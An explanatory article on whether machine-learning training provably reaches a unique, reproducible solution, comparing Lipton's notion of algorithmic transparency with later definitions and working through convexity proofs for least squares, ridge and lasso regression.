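# Algorithmic Transparency of Learning Systems: Whether Learned Solutions Are Unique and Reproducible

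## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Algorithmic transparency is a property of some learning algorithms. A learning algorithm is the procedure that takes data, settings and random numbers and returns a model, which then turns new inputs into predictions. In 2016, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton described an algorithm as transparent when we can prove that its training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Later writers have used the phrase for other things, so we will call this meaning "Lipton's sense".

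In one paragraph of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives linear models as an example of algorithmic transparency. A linear model predicts by multiplying each input by a number and adding up the results. For such models, Lipton writes, "we understand the shape of the error surface", which is the plot of the model's error against every possible setting of its adjustable numbers. We can also prove that training "will converge to a unique solution, even for previously unseen datasets". Lipton says only that this gives some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself automatically on new data. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, lacks this transparency. Its training methods plainly work, but nobody could explain how, or guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. The paragraph ends by noting that humans have none of the forms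 of transparency on Lipton's list.

That list has two other entries, and both concern the finished model. A model has simulatability if a person can take an input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, number and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own, as when one branch of a decision tree reads "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Neither follows from algorithmic transparency. A linear model with a million inputs can have a provably unique solution and still involve too many calculations for a person to work through. Lipton thinks there is often a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability, because linear models tend to need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep ones, and processed inputs are hard to interpret. The version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*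 published in *Communications of the ACM* kept the paragraph on algorithms almost word for word, but changed "we understand" the error surface to "you may understand" it.

The idea is a little older than the paper and appears in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an essay Lipton wrote for the data-science website KDnuggets in April 2015. A note at the top points readers to the 2016 paper as the refined version. In one sense given in the essay, a model is interpretable if someone understands how the algorithm chose it from its family, could say whether it is the best in that family, and has some idea beforehand how well it will do on new examples. Lipton adds that researchers understand the optimisation of linear models better, but does not mention convergence or uniqueness, or use the phrase "algorithmic transparency". Lipton also concedes that people outside machine learning who ask for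 interpretability usually want to know about the model and do not mean this kind of analysis.

Ten years later, Lipton's contrast between linear and deep models mostly still holds. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) credit the classical theories with "clean end-to-end guarantees" for simple learning systems and report no such unified framework for neural networks. They are optimistic that a theory is coming, but they put accurate predictions of the average case ahead of rigorous bounds on the worst case. Such a theory could predict how training usually goes, whereas algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense requires a proof that holds for any dataset.

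### The vocabulary, on a line through three points

*Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, fits a straight line to three points with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and observed outputs 1, 1 and 0. No straight line passes through all three, so the task is to find the one that comes closest. The line's intercept *a* and slope *b* are adjustable numbers called weights. They define the learned function, which multiplies the input by *b* and adds *a*.

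To say which line is best we need an objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. The textbook takes half the average squared miss:

L(a, b) = (1/6) × [(a − 1)² + (a + b − 1)² + (a + 2b)²]

The objective reaches its lowest value only at a = 7/6 and b = −1/2. That line passes 1/6 above each outer point and 1/3 below the middle one, which makes the objective 1/36.

For a problem this small, a formula gives the answer directly. Larger models need gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections to the weights. In this example both weights start at 0, where the objective is 1/3. Each weight's gradient is the rate at which the objective rises as that weight grows. The gradients are −2/3 for the intercept and −1/3 for the slope, so increasing either weight lowers the objective. Each step moves the weights against their gradients, by an amount that the step size controls. With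 a step size of 0.3, the weights become 0.2 and 0.1, and the objective drops to 0.215. After about fifty steps, the distance to the best line is about a hundredth of what it was at the start. Training has converged when further steps no longer change anything that matters.

Training programs usually start from small random weights instead of zeros, and when there are millions of examples, they usually estimate each correction from a small random batch. A seed is the number that fixes all these random choices, and a run is one execution of training, from starting weights to finished model.

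The three-point objective has the shape of a bowl, and the technical word for bowl-shaped is convex: a straight line between any two points on the graph never dips below the graph. If the graph curves upward everywhere, the objective is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. (Suppose it had two, equally low. The graph between them would have to sag below both, and then neither would be a minimum.)

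Neural networks do not have this shape. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The activity of the units between input and output is the network's representation of that input. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, so no ordinary network has a single best setting.

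### What has to agree

So "the same solution" is too vague to test. Someone who says that two runs gave the same result might mean that the weights match bit for bit, or that they differ only by symmetries, which are changes to the weights, such as that swap, that leave the learned function unchanged. They might mean that the learned functions match, or only that the predictions match on most inputs. They might also mean that the models' representations match, or that a researcher would give the same explanation of how each model works.

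Two networks with identical weights have the same internal representation and compute the same function, but a match in either of the last two does not guarantee a match in the other. These kinds of sameness therefore cannot be ranked in a single order. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies linear networks with one hidden layer, which are simple enough to describe every optimal setting of the weights exactly. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it changes the representation but not the output. More generally, the incoming weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the outgoing weights are multiplied by its inverse, so a vast range of representations can produce the same output. In a task that placed items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose optimal weights for which the items' representations, when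 plotted, drew an elephant. Two networks can also share a representation and compute different functions from it.

Even a fixed set of weights can have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched exhaustively for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour unaided. They found many that did so without error, and for each circuit, several interpretations of what its units computed fitted equally well. The network's small size made the exhaustive search possible, and Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts well and helps people control the model. Still, two careful analysts could reach incompatible explanations of the same weights.

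The table compares two runs of the same network design and ignores rounding.

| If two runs agree on | they must also agree on | but they can differ in |
|---|---|---|
| every bit of the weights | learned function, predictions, representations | the explanation: one XOR network supports several (Méloux and colleagues) |
| weights up to reordering of units | learned function, predictions | the bits: swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights, and the order of the representation with it |
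| learned function | predictions on every input | weights, even after reordering: a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are zero can have any incoming weights. Also representations: the elephant (Braun and colleagues) |
| predictions on most inputs | nothing else here | the learned function: pass marks of 50 and 51 agree on everyone except those who score 50 |
| representations | nothing else here | predictions: the same hidden activity can feed different outgoing weights |
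| explanation | predictions, where the explanation is exact | weights: the same algorithm can sit in different units |

For most people affected by a model, such as someone refused a loan, the learned function matters most, or perhaps its predictions on most inputs. The order of the hidden units makes no difference to them. But the model's internals also matter to a researcher who hopes to explain one trained model and apply that explanation to the next.

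### What may change between runs

Agreement is trivial if nothing varies. Anyone who claims that solutions are the same therefore also has to specify which variations the claim holds across, and the three-point line shows how much the claim depends on that choice.

| What changes | What happens to the fitted line |
|---|---|
| nothing | the same two weights, to the last bit, if the software is deterministic |
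| hardware or software | the same line to several decimals, with last digits that may move |
| seed, through the starting weights | the same line, given a suitable step size and enough steps |
| data order | the same line if every step uses all three points. If each step uses one random point and the step size stays constant, training keeps hovering around the best line and ends slightly off it, in a different place each time |
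| data sample: new points from the same source | a different best line, likely close to the old one if the sample is large |
| dataset: points from another source, or with errors in them | a different best line, possibly far away |
| task: another quantity to predict | no reason to expect any resemblance, though there may again be exactly one best line |

The textbook illustrates the second row by repeating the three-point fit in four software libraries. All four return 1.1667 and −0.5. The chapter also prints a check that would equal zero in exact arithmetic but is two, three, four or five ten-millionths, depending on the library. These differences come from rounding, which is harmless here but less so over millions of steps.

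Some of the rows have established names. A run is deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software and inputs, and bitwise reproducible if the result is also identical to the last bit on different hardware. An algorithm is replicable if it very probably gives the same output on two independent samples from the same source, provided its random numbers stay the same. These terms are easy to confuse, but a vendor who shows that a run is deterministic has not shown that it is bitwise reproducible, and neither property is evidence that the algorithm is replicable.

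### Existence, uniqueness, convergence and repetition

Lipton's sentence about linear models claims that a solution exists, that it is unique, and that the algorithm reaches it. Readers tend to add a fourth claim, that rerunning the algorithm gives the same result. Each of these claims can fail while others hold.

Existence is the condition people forget. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, but it may have none. For example, e^(−w) is strictly convex because it curves upward everywhere, but it has no minimum because it approaches zero as *w* grows without ever reaching it.

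Uniqueness can fail even for a straight line. Suppose all three points had the input 1. Every line through their average output at 1 would then fit equally well, whatever its slope, but the lines would give different predictions for every other input. In the earlier edition of the textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2022), the chapter on linear regression gives the problem only one minimum and attaches no condition. The current edition includes the condition that the input columns must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With redundant columns, or with more columns than examples, infinitely many settings tie for best. Lipton's sentence needs the same condition, which matters in practice because models with more inputs than examples are common.

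Even when a function has only one minimum, gradient descent may not reach it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* uses the example of 0.1x² + 2y², a long narrow valley whose only minimum is at the origin. With a step size of 0.476, gradient descent needs 47 steps to bring both coordinates within one per cent of their starting distance from the origin. At 0.49 it needs 113. At 0.5 it never succeeds, because the steep coordinate keeps jumping between −2 and 2. The step size has to stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which for the three-point line is about 0.84. Google's beginner course page *Linear regression* states that gradient descent will always find the global minimum of a convex objective. This holds only if the step size is below the limit. Braun and colleagues similarly warn that although every local minimum in their own networks is global, this does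 not guarantee that a gradient method converges.

Repetition is the easiest of the four to observe and probably the most misleading. For example, the function x·cos(0.15πx) has several local minima. Gradient descent starting at x = 10 with a step size of 0.5 settles at 7.27 every time. With a step size of 2, it settles near −1.82. A developer who only reran the first version, without varying anything, would see perfect repetition and might mistake it for uniqueness.

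The opposite case matters more for Lipton's phrase about unseen datasets. The textbook places twenty points exactly on a line of slope 2 and then corrupts one label, as a typing error might. The algorithm finds the single best slope for each version of the data, but that slope changes from 2.00 to 22.88. A proof of the kind Lipton describes covers both datasets, because it guarantees one solution for each dataset, however far apart the solutions are. It does not establish the much stronger claim that the model will behave the same after retraining.

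These points suggest an order of work for an assessor. The first step is to complete the definition by stating what must agree and across which changes. The next is to check whether a solution exists and is unique, since these are properties of the objective and a proof can settle them before training. If both hold, convergence depends on the step size and the stopping rule, and runs that converge agree across seeds up to the precision at which training stops. Agreement across fresh data still needs a separate argument. If uniqueness fails, as it does for neural networks, the assessor needs to find out whether the solutions differ only in their weights or also in the function they compute, and whether training reaches the same function anyway. Questions that theory cannot settle require measurement. It helps to make a single run repeat exactly before comparing seeds, because otherwise the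 effect of the seed can't be separated from the effect of the machine. The assessor can then compare representations and explanations, and should leave the question of whether the result counts as transparency until after that.

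## Choosing a definition of transparency

A supplier who promises "algorithmic transparency" may be referring to a theorem about training or only to a completed government form. Both uses are well established, and there are several others. Evidence for one often doesn't support another, so an assessor has to establish which property the supplier is claiming before asking for proof.

### How the phrase moved from training to the trained model

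Many surveys of explainable AI take the phrase "algorithmic transparency" from Lipton's list but use it in a different sense. The widely cited survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), already does this. It keeps Lipton's three levels and cites Lipton for them, but defines algorithmic transparency as the user's ability "to understand the process followed by the model to produce any given output". That process is prediction, which turns one input into one output, whereas Lipton's paragraph was about training, which turns a dataset into a model.

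Barredo Arrieta and colleagues retain traces of the older meaning, since they still use the linear model as their example and point to its error surface. They conclude that the user can understand "how the model will act in every situation it may face", but this doesn't follow. An error surface shows which weights training will favour, whereas a finished model's treatment of a new loan applicant depends on the final values of those weights. Lipton's claim about unseen datasets seems to have become a claim about unseen cases.

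Over the next few years, training dropped out of the definition. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, write of "the procedure the model goes through in order to generate its output". Their example is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the stored cases most similar to a new one and copies their label. They mention training only to explain that neural networks do not qualify because the loss function is "elusive" and training can only approximate its solution. Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022), in *Greybox XAI*, repeat the 2019 wording almost exactly (the two papers share four authors) but leave out the error surface. They list six types of model as "always algorithmically transparent", including linear regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours.

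*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigns each method to the one of Lipton's levels that fits it best. It counts a model as algorithmically transparent if anyone can inspect the whole calculation that turns an input into an output. Its examples are k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, which combines separate estimates of how common each feature is in each class. The paper moves linear regression to a different level by classing linear models as decomposable, and it classes decision trees as simulatable. Lipton defined algorithmic transparency by how training ends, but its standard example is now k-nearest neighbours, which hardly trains at all because it just stores the data.

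The new meaning also changes how the levels relate to each other. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent, so algorithmic transparency becomes the weakest level. Their summary table classes a linear model as simulatable when its inputs are few and readable, as decomposable when there are too many inputs to hold in mind, and as only algorithmically transparent when the inputs are "too complex to be analyzed without mathematical tools".

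In Lipton's sense, transparency at one level does not guarantee it at another, because a model that anyone can follow may come from training that has no single answer. Suppose a bank's records contain two yes-or-no columns, one for owning a home and one for having home insurance, and every past applicant gave the same answer to both. A decision tree that splits on the first column fits the records exactly as well as one that splits on the second. Anyone can read either tree, but the two will give different predictions for a homeowner who applies without insurance. Proving that a tree is optimal does not make it the only solution. One method that Billa and colleagues tested searches for provably optimal trees, and here it could return either tree with a valid proof that no other does better.

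Support vector machines, by contrast, nearly meet Lipton's standard. They separate two classes by the widest possible margin, and their standard training objective is convex with one best set of weights, although a constant offset can sometimes vary. Yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rate them as failing all three levels of transparency, and Belle and Papantonis enter "not applicable" under each.

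To satisfy the newer definition, a supplier would have to hand over the trained model and show that an analyst can work out mathematically how it behaves across its inputs. But nobody has specified how much analysis is enough. A neural network is also a formula, and mathematicians can prove some things about it. Belle and Papantonis write that the distinction is not binary, and that it is a "convention" to treat trees and linear regression as transparent and deep learning as opaque. An assessor who uses this definition should therefore ask which facts about the model's behaviour the supplier can derive.

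### Whether the computer preserves the function

In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) start from what regulators want. They describe algorithmic transparency as the requirement that the factors determining a decision be visible to legislators, operators, users and anyone else affected. In their view, accountability and a right to explanation both depend on transparency, since nobody can assign blame for a decision or explain it without knowing those factors.

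They then formalise part of this by treating the problem as a function f from inputs to outputs, whose inputs are by definition all the factors that ought to matter. An algorithm realises f if it returns f(x) for every input x. Its implementation on a given type of computer is transparent if running it there leaves f unchanged. Anything else that affects the result, such as the way the machine describes a number, is a hidden factor.

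A digital computer cannot store most real numbers in full, so it works with descriptions of them. It can only represent π, for example, by a procedure that supplies fractions as close to π as required. Formally, a description of x is a sequence of fractions r₁, r₂, r₃, … whose k-th term is within 2⁻ᵏ of x. The same number has many such descriptions, and a transparent implementation has to give the same answer for all of them.

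This definition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a rule approves every applicant whose score is at least 1. The number 1 can be described by the sequence 1, 1, 1, … or by 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. However far a program reads into the second sequence, it can't rule out that the score is very slightly below 1. It must either guess, and sometimes be wrong, or wait forever. So a decision tree with a single split, one of the easiest models to read, fails this definition if its inputs can be any real number, but passes if they are whole numbers, which a computer can store exactly.

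Boche and colleagues compare two idealised machines. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, works on finite strings of symbols, so it has to handle real numbers through descriptions like those above, with a guaranteed bound on the error. A Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, which they use as a rough model of analog hardware, stores real numbers exactly and adds, multiplies and compares them without error, so it can compute the approval rule. For each machine, they show that a transparent implementation of f exists if and only if the machine can compute f.

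Their test case is a family of inverse problems, in which the task is to reconstruct an image x from measurements

y = Ax + e

where A describes the measuring device and e is noise. MRI and CT scanners face problems of this kind, usually with fewer measurements than there are unknown values in the image. Many images then fit the same measurements, and a further rule has to choose among them. A common choice, basis pursuit, takes the image whose entries have the smallest total size, among all those that match the measurements to within a tolerance ε:

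minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε

Several images may still tie as the best solution. Boche and colleagues accept any of them, as long as some computable rule picks one for each input. Lipton's definition, by contrast, requires a unique solution.

For any fixed tolerance between 0 and 1/4, no Turing machine can solve basis pursuit for every A and y of a given size. The proof uses sets of whole numbers for which a program can confirm that a number belongs but can't always establish that it doesn't. It encodes such a set in a list of reconstruction problems, so that a general solver could decide whether any given number belongs. No program can do that, so no general solver exists. Accepting approximate answers doesn't avoid the problem, because there is a limit to how accurate any algorithm can be across all inputs. The limit holds even for well-conditioned problems, where small changes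 in the data should have little effect on the solution.

A BSS machine, by contrast, can solve basis pursuit for real-valued images. It cannot solve the closely related square-root lasso, because it cannot compute square roots. Squaring one term of that objective makes the problem solvable.

This does not make analog computers more trustworthy in practice. Nobody has built a machine that stores real numbers exactly, and Boche and colleagues acknowledge that physical noise may make such a machine impossible. A BSS machine given the same approximating sequences as a Turing machine has essentially the same limits. Even in theory, its method for basis pursuit may take far too long to be useful. The negative result also rules out only a single program that handles every device and every measurement of a given size, so a program for one particular scanner may well exist. Boche and colleagues expect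 some trade-off between how general a solver is and how transparent it can be.

Running an already trained network is much easier. If its parts are computable, as they are in common designs, the whole network is too, and an ideal digital computer can run it without altering its function. Ordinary software rounds to a fixed number of digits, so it doesn't guarantee this. A neural network can therefore pass this test but fail the one in the surveys, since nobody may be able to follow how it reaches its outputs. Conversely, basis pursuit is a textbook formula that is readily analyzed mathematically, but it has no transparent general implementation on a digital computer.

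For this reason, Boche and colleagues treat a transparent implementation as a minimum requirement. In deep learning, the true function f is often unknown, and each factor's influence may be unclear even when the computer runs the trained network faithfully. A supplier who relies on this definition needs to state what f is, prove that the machine can compute it, and separately show which factors drove a given decision.

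### Disclosure in law and government

Governments tend to use the word in a more practical sense, to mean giving people information about a system. The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent example. On its overview page, *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the law partly by the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether, for instance, a job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

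The main provision for systems of that kind is Article 13, which covers high-risk uses such as sorting CVs and scoring credit. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, their operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, so the article serves the employer or the bank and gives the applicant nothing directly. The provider has to supply instructions that cover, among other things:

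- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy and robustness, and the circumstances that could affect them
- foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- measures for human oversight
- information about the training data, where appropriate

The article does not require source code or any proof about training. The clause closest to Lipton's concern with self-retraining systems requires the instructions to list any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had predetermined at the time of the first conformity assessment. This could cover scheduled retraining, but a list of planned changes is far weaker than a guarantee about the outcome of retraining.

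As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply, so a supplier who claims to comply with it is describing preparation for a future duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the start dates are now 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety rules.

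The European Commission explains that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking rule, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. All of these duties concern the presence of AI, so a company can meet them for its chatbot without anybody understanding how the chatbot works.

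The United Kingdom government uses the phrase in the title of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template it first published in 2021. Public bodies use the template to describe the algorithmic tools that help them make decisions or that deal with the public. Each record opens with a short summary for general readers, followed by a longer part that explains who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data and model it uses, and what risks it carries. The government publishes the records online, and in 2024 it made the standard mandatory for central government departments.

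Disclosure is in principle the easiest of these properties to check, because the assessor can compare a document with a list of required entries, though confirming that the entries are true may take an audit. Disclosure is also independent of Lipton's property. A department could publish a complete and accurate record for a language model whose behaviour after retraining nobody can predict, while a lender could keep a linear model secret even though its training has a provably unique solution.

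### Opacity to whom, and of what

Philosophers and social scientists have instead asked what makes a computation opaque. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), where a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all, as when a simulation runs through more steps than anyone could examine in a lifetime.

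On this account, a process is transparent or opaque only relative to a particular person. A small decision tree is transparent to the loan officer who has it on the desk, but not to the applicant who never sees it. An assessor would have to name the person, list the relevant elements and check that the person knows them.

Whether transparency in Lipton's sense provides enough knowledge to satisfy Humphreys's definition depends on which elements of training are relevant for the purpose at hand. If every step is relevant, then training a linear model with a million inputs is opaque to all of us. If only the final solution matters, a proof that it is unique can supply much of the missing knowledge without anyone examining the steps.

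In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states; technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code; and the mismatch between the way machine learning optimises over very many dimensions and the way people reason. Each needs a different remedy. Publishing a language model's weights ends the secrecy but doesn't reduce the mismatch, while a short scoring formula that a bank guards as a trade secret is opaque only because it is secret. Technical illiteracy can be a problem even with a linear model, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede may need charts or other explanations for a non-expert audience.

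Lipton's sense of transparency concerns only the part of the mismatch that arises in training. With a uniqueness proof, an expert can know that the optimisation leads to a single solution, whatever the number of dimensions. The proof does not give the applicant access to the model or help them understand it.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what is known about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular execution, including the hardware and the input data. It is possible to have one kind without another. A developer might publish all the code for a neural network and log every detail of its training,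 and still not know what rule the network has learned. Someone who runs a standard regression in a closed commercial package knows the algorithm but can't inspect the code.

Functional transparency is the closest of Creel's three kinds to Lipton's sense, if we apply it to the learning algorithm rather than the trained model. Someone with the proof knows that training computes the objective's only minimum. They also don't need to know some details of individual runs, such as which seed produced the model. But the proof assumes that the code correctly implements the mathematics and that the data arrived intact. A bug or a corrupted file can violate these assumptions even though the theorem is still true, and an assessor can find such a fault only by inspecting the code and the run.

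### The definitions applied to three systems

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If the penalty is positive, the objective has exactly one minimum on any dataset. The decision tree in the table has a few splits and takes whole-number inputs unless otherwise noted in the entry. The large language model is a neural network of the kind used in current chatbots.

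| Definition | Ridge regression | Small decision tree | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton's sense: training provably reaches one solution on any dataset | passes, given a method that converges | can fail: two identical columns give two equally good trees | fails: reordering hidden units gives equally good weights, and no proof covers the learned function |
| Analysts can follow the process from input to output (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | passes | passes | fails |
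| The computer leaves the function unaltered (Boche and colleagues) | passes on an ideal digital computer | passes, but fails at the threshold if inputs can be any real number | a trained model passes on an ideal digital computer, though the factors behind an output may stay hidden |
| Disclosure (AI Act, UK standard) | depends on what the owner publishes | depends on what the owner publishes | can pass with full documentation |
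| No relevant element is unknown to a given person (Humphreys) | passes for an expert if the inputs are few | passes for anyone who has the tree and can read it | fails for everyone at present, if what the model has learned is relevant |
| Free of secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch (Burrell) | mismatch is slight if the inputs are few; the rest depends on owner and reader | little or no mismatch; secrecy depends on the owner | mismatch remains even if the owner publishes everything |
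| Functional, structural and run transparency (Creel) | functional passes; the others need open code and a log of the run | functional passes; the others need open code and a log of the run | functional fails for what the model has learned; open code and logs can supply much of the rest |

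## Checking whether the training objective has one solution

Lipton's definition requires a proof, which is short for well-behaved objectives. The proof shows that the objective has at most one minimum, that a minimum exists, and that gradient descent reaches it. Checking whether a particular model meets the proof's conditions is harder, and several common linear models don't meet them.

### The standard proof

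The training objective f is a function of the list of weights w. If f is strictly convex, it has at most one minimum, because if two different points were both minima, f would be even lower between them.

A convex function that is not strictly convex can have flat stretches. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that such a function has no minimum, one minimum, or infinitely many, because every point on the line segment between two minima is also a minimum.

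The earlier example e^(−w) is strictly convex but has no minimum, because its curvature approaches zero as w grows. Strong convexity rules this out by keeping the curvature at or above a fixed positive number μ. Formally, f is μ-strongly convex if f(w) − (μ/2)‖w‖² is convex, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The graph of f then lies above an upward-opening bowl, so f rises without limit in every direction and must have a minimum.

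Convergence also needs a ceiling on the curvature, L. With a step size of 1/L, Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that after t steps the distance to the minimum w* satisfies

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − μ/L)^t ‖w_0 − w*‖²

To see why, let g be the gradient at w_t and expand the square after one step:

‖w_(t+1) − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − (2/L) g·(w_t − w*) + (1/L²)‖g‖²

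Let G be the amount by which f(w_t) exceeds the minimum. Strong convexity makes g·(w_t − w*) at least G + (μ/2)‖w_t − w*‖², and the ceiling makes ‖g‖² at most 2LG. Substituting both bounds cancels the terms in G and leaves at most (1 − μ/L)‖w_t − w*‖².

The ratio L/μ is the condition number. If it is 100, each step removes at least 1 per cent of the squared distance, so about 1,375 steps are enough for a millionfold reduction even in the worst case. A sharper theorem in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) guarantees the same reduction in 346 steps with a step size of 2/(μ + L). The three-point line from earlier has a condition number of only about 8.5.

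Both μ and L depend on the data, so a system that retrains itself may need a new step size for each dataset. Suppose the system keeps the step size of 0.3 that worked for the three-point line, but the next dataset records the same inputs in units ten times smaller, as 0, 10 and 20. L rises from 2.4 to 167, and the largest safe step size falls from 0.84 to 0.012. Training then diverges, although the objective still has exactly one minimum.

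### Least squares and its penalties

Least squares, the method used to fit the three-point line, minimises the sum of the squared errors. Garrigos and Gower note that this objective is strongly convex exactly when the columns of the data matrix are linearly independent.

The bank with identical columns for home ownership and home insurance fails this condition. Suppose it fits a linear score with weights w₁ and w₂ and no intercept, and applicants who have both a home and insurance should score 2. Applicants with neither score 0 whatever the weights, so the bank minimises

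(2 − w₁ − w₂)²

Every pair of weights that sums to 2 is optimal, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1000, −998). These pairs all give past applicants the same scores, but a homeowner without insurance scores w₁, which could be any number. Tibshirani (2012) points out in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that whenever the columns are dependent, some feature has a positive weight in one least-squares solution and a negative weight in another.

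A training curve that falls quickly is not evidence that the solution is unique. With a step size of 1/4, gradient descent solves the bank's problem in a single step from any start, but it reaches (1, 1) from (0, 0) and a different solution, (3, −1), from (5, 1). Garrigos and Gower explain that least squares always satisfies a weaker condition, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, under which the objective falls just as fast even if it has many minima.

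Dependent columns are not always harmful. Lipton mentions that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models on columns that record which band an applicant falls into, such as a band of debt ratios. If a lender keeps a column for every band and also fits an intercept, the weights are not unique, because the band columns always add up to 1. But every future applicant will also fall into exactly one band, so all the solutions give that applicant the same score. The bank's two columns matched only by coincidence. An assessor who finds dependent columns should ask whether they are dependent by definition or only in this dataset.

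Ridge regression removes the ambiguity by penalising squared weights. For the bank, adding 0.1(w₁² + w₂²) forces w₁ = w₂ = 0.952. In general, the minimiser of ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where X holds the data and y the targets, is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The penalty makes the objective strongly convex whatever X contains, so ridge regression has one solution on every dataset. It also makes the fit slightly worse, with applicants who have both a home and insurance now scoring 1.905 instead of 2.

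This guarantee assumes that λ is fixed in advance. Developers often choose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. *Can we globally optimize cross-validation loss?* (Stephenson, Frangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this error can have several local minima as λ varies. Two searches could therefore choose different values of λ, each with its own unique model.

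The lasso penalises absolute values instead. Adding 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|) to the bank's objective leaves every non-negative split of 1.95 between the two weights optimal, so the homeowner without insurance can score anything from 0 to 1.95. Many people prefer the lasso because it sets some weights to exactly zero and so seems to pick out the features that matter, but here one solution uses only home ownership and another uses only insurance.

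Tibshirani proves that all lasso solutions for a given dataset and penalty make the same predictions on the training examples and have the same total absolute weight, and that no two give a feature weights of opposite sign. But the solutions can use different features. In an example with five observations and ten features, where the fourth feature was the average of the second and third, one algorithm gave the fourth feature a weight of 0.497 and another gave it zero.

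Tibshirani then used linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the range of each weight across all solutions. The first feature's weight was always −0.893, while the second's could lie anywhere between 0.246 and 0.869. The third and fourth features could each drop out, but not both at once. An assessor can run the same calculation on any lasso model to find which of the selected features are needed.

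The lasso has a unique solution when the columns are independent, but Tibshirani gives a weaker condition, called general position, that is also enough. Each column and its mirror image through the origin are points in a space with one dimension per example. Among points from different columns, no line through two may pass through a third, no plane through three may contain a fourth, and so on. Features drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one, even when there are far more features than examples.

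Schneider and Tardivel (2020), in *The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation*, observe that if all features are yes-or-no, coded as +1 or −1, and there are more features than examples, then for some set of targets the training objective has more than one solution.

Even general position is stricter than necessary. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (Ewald and Schneider, 2017) gives an exact criterion and an example dataset with columns (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The first two columns are identical, yet the lasso solution is unique for every set of targets. The lasso uses a column only if its match with the remaining error reaches a threshold that no column may exceed. In this dataset, neither duplicate can reach the threshold without another column exceeding it, so neither ever gets a nonzero weight.

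Checking the exact criterion on a large dataset may be impractical. *The Geometry and Well-Posedness of Sparse Regularized Linear Regression* (Everink, Dong and Andersen, 2024) shows that for several penalties of this kind, it is co-NP-hard to verify that the problem is well-behaved for all possible targets, which makes an efficient general test unlikely. For one dataset with known targets, the assessor can more easily check whether the columns that reach the threshold are linearly independent. If they are, the solution is unique. The developer can also guarantee a unique solution on every dataset by adding a small squared penalty to the lasso, which turns it into the elastic net.

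### Support vector machines

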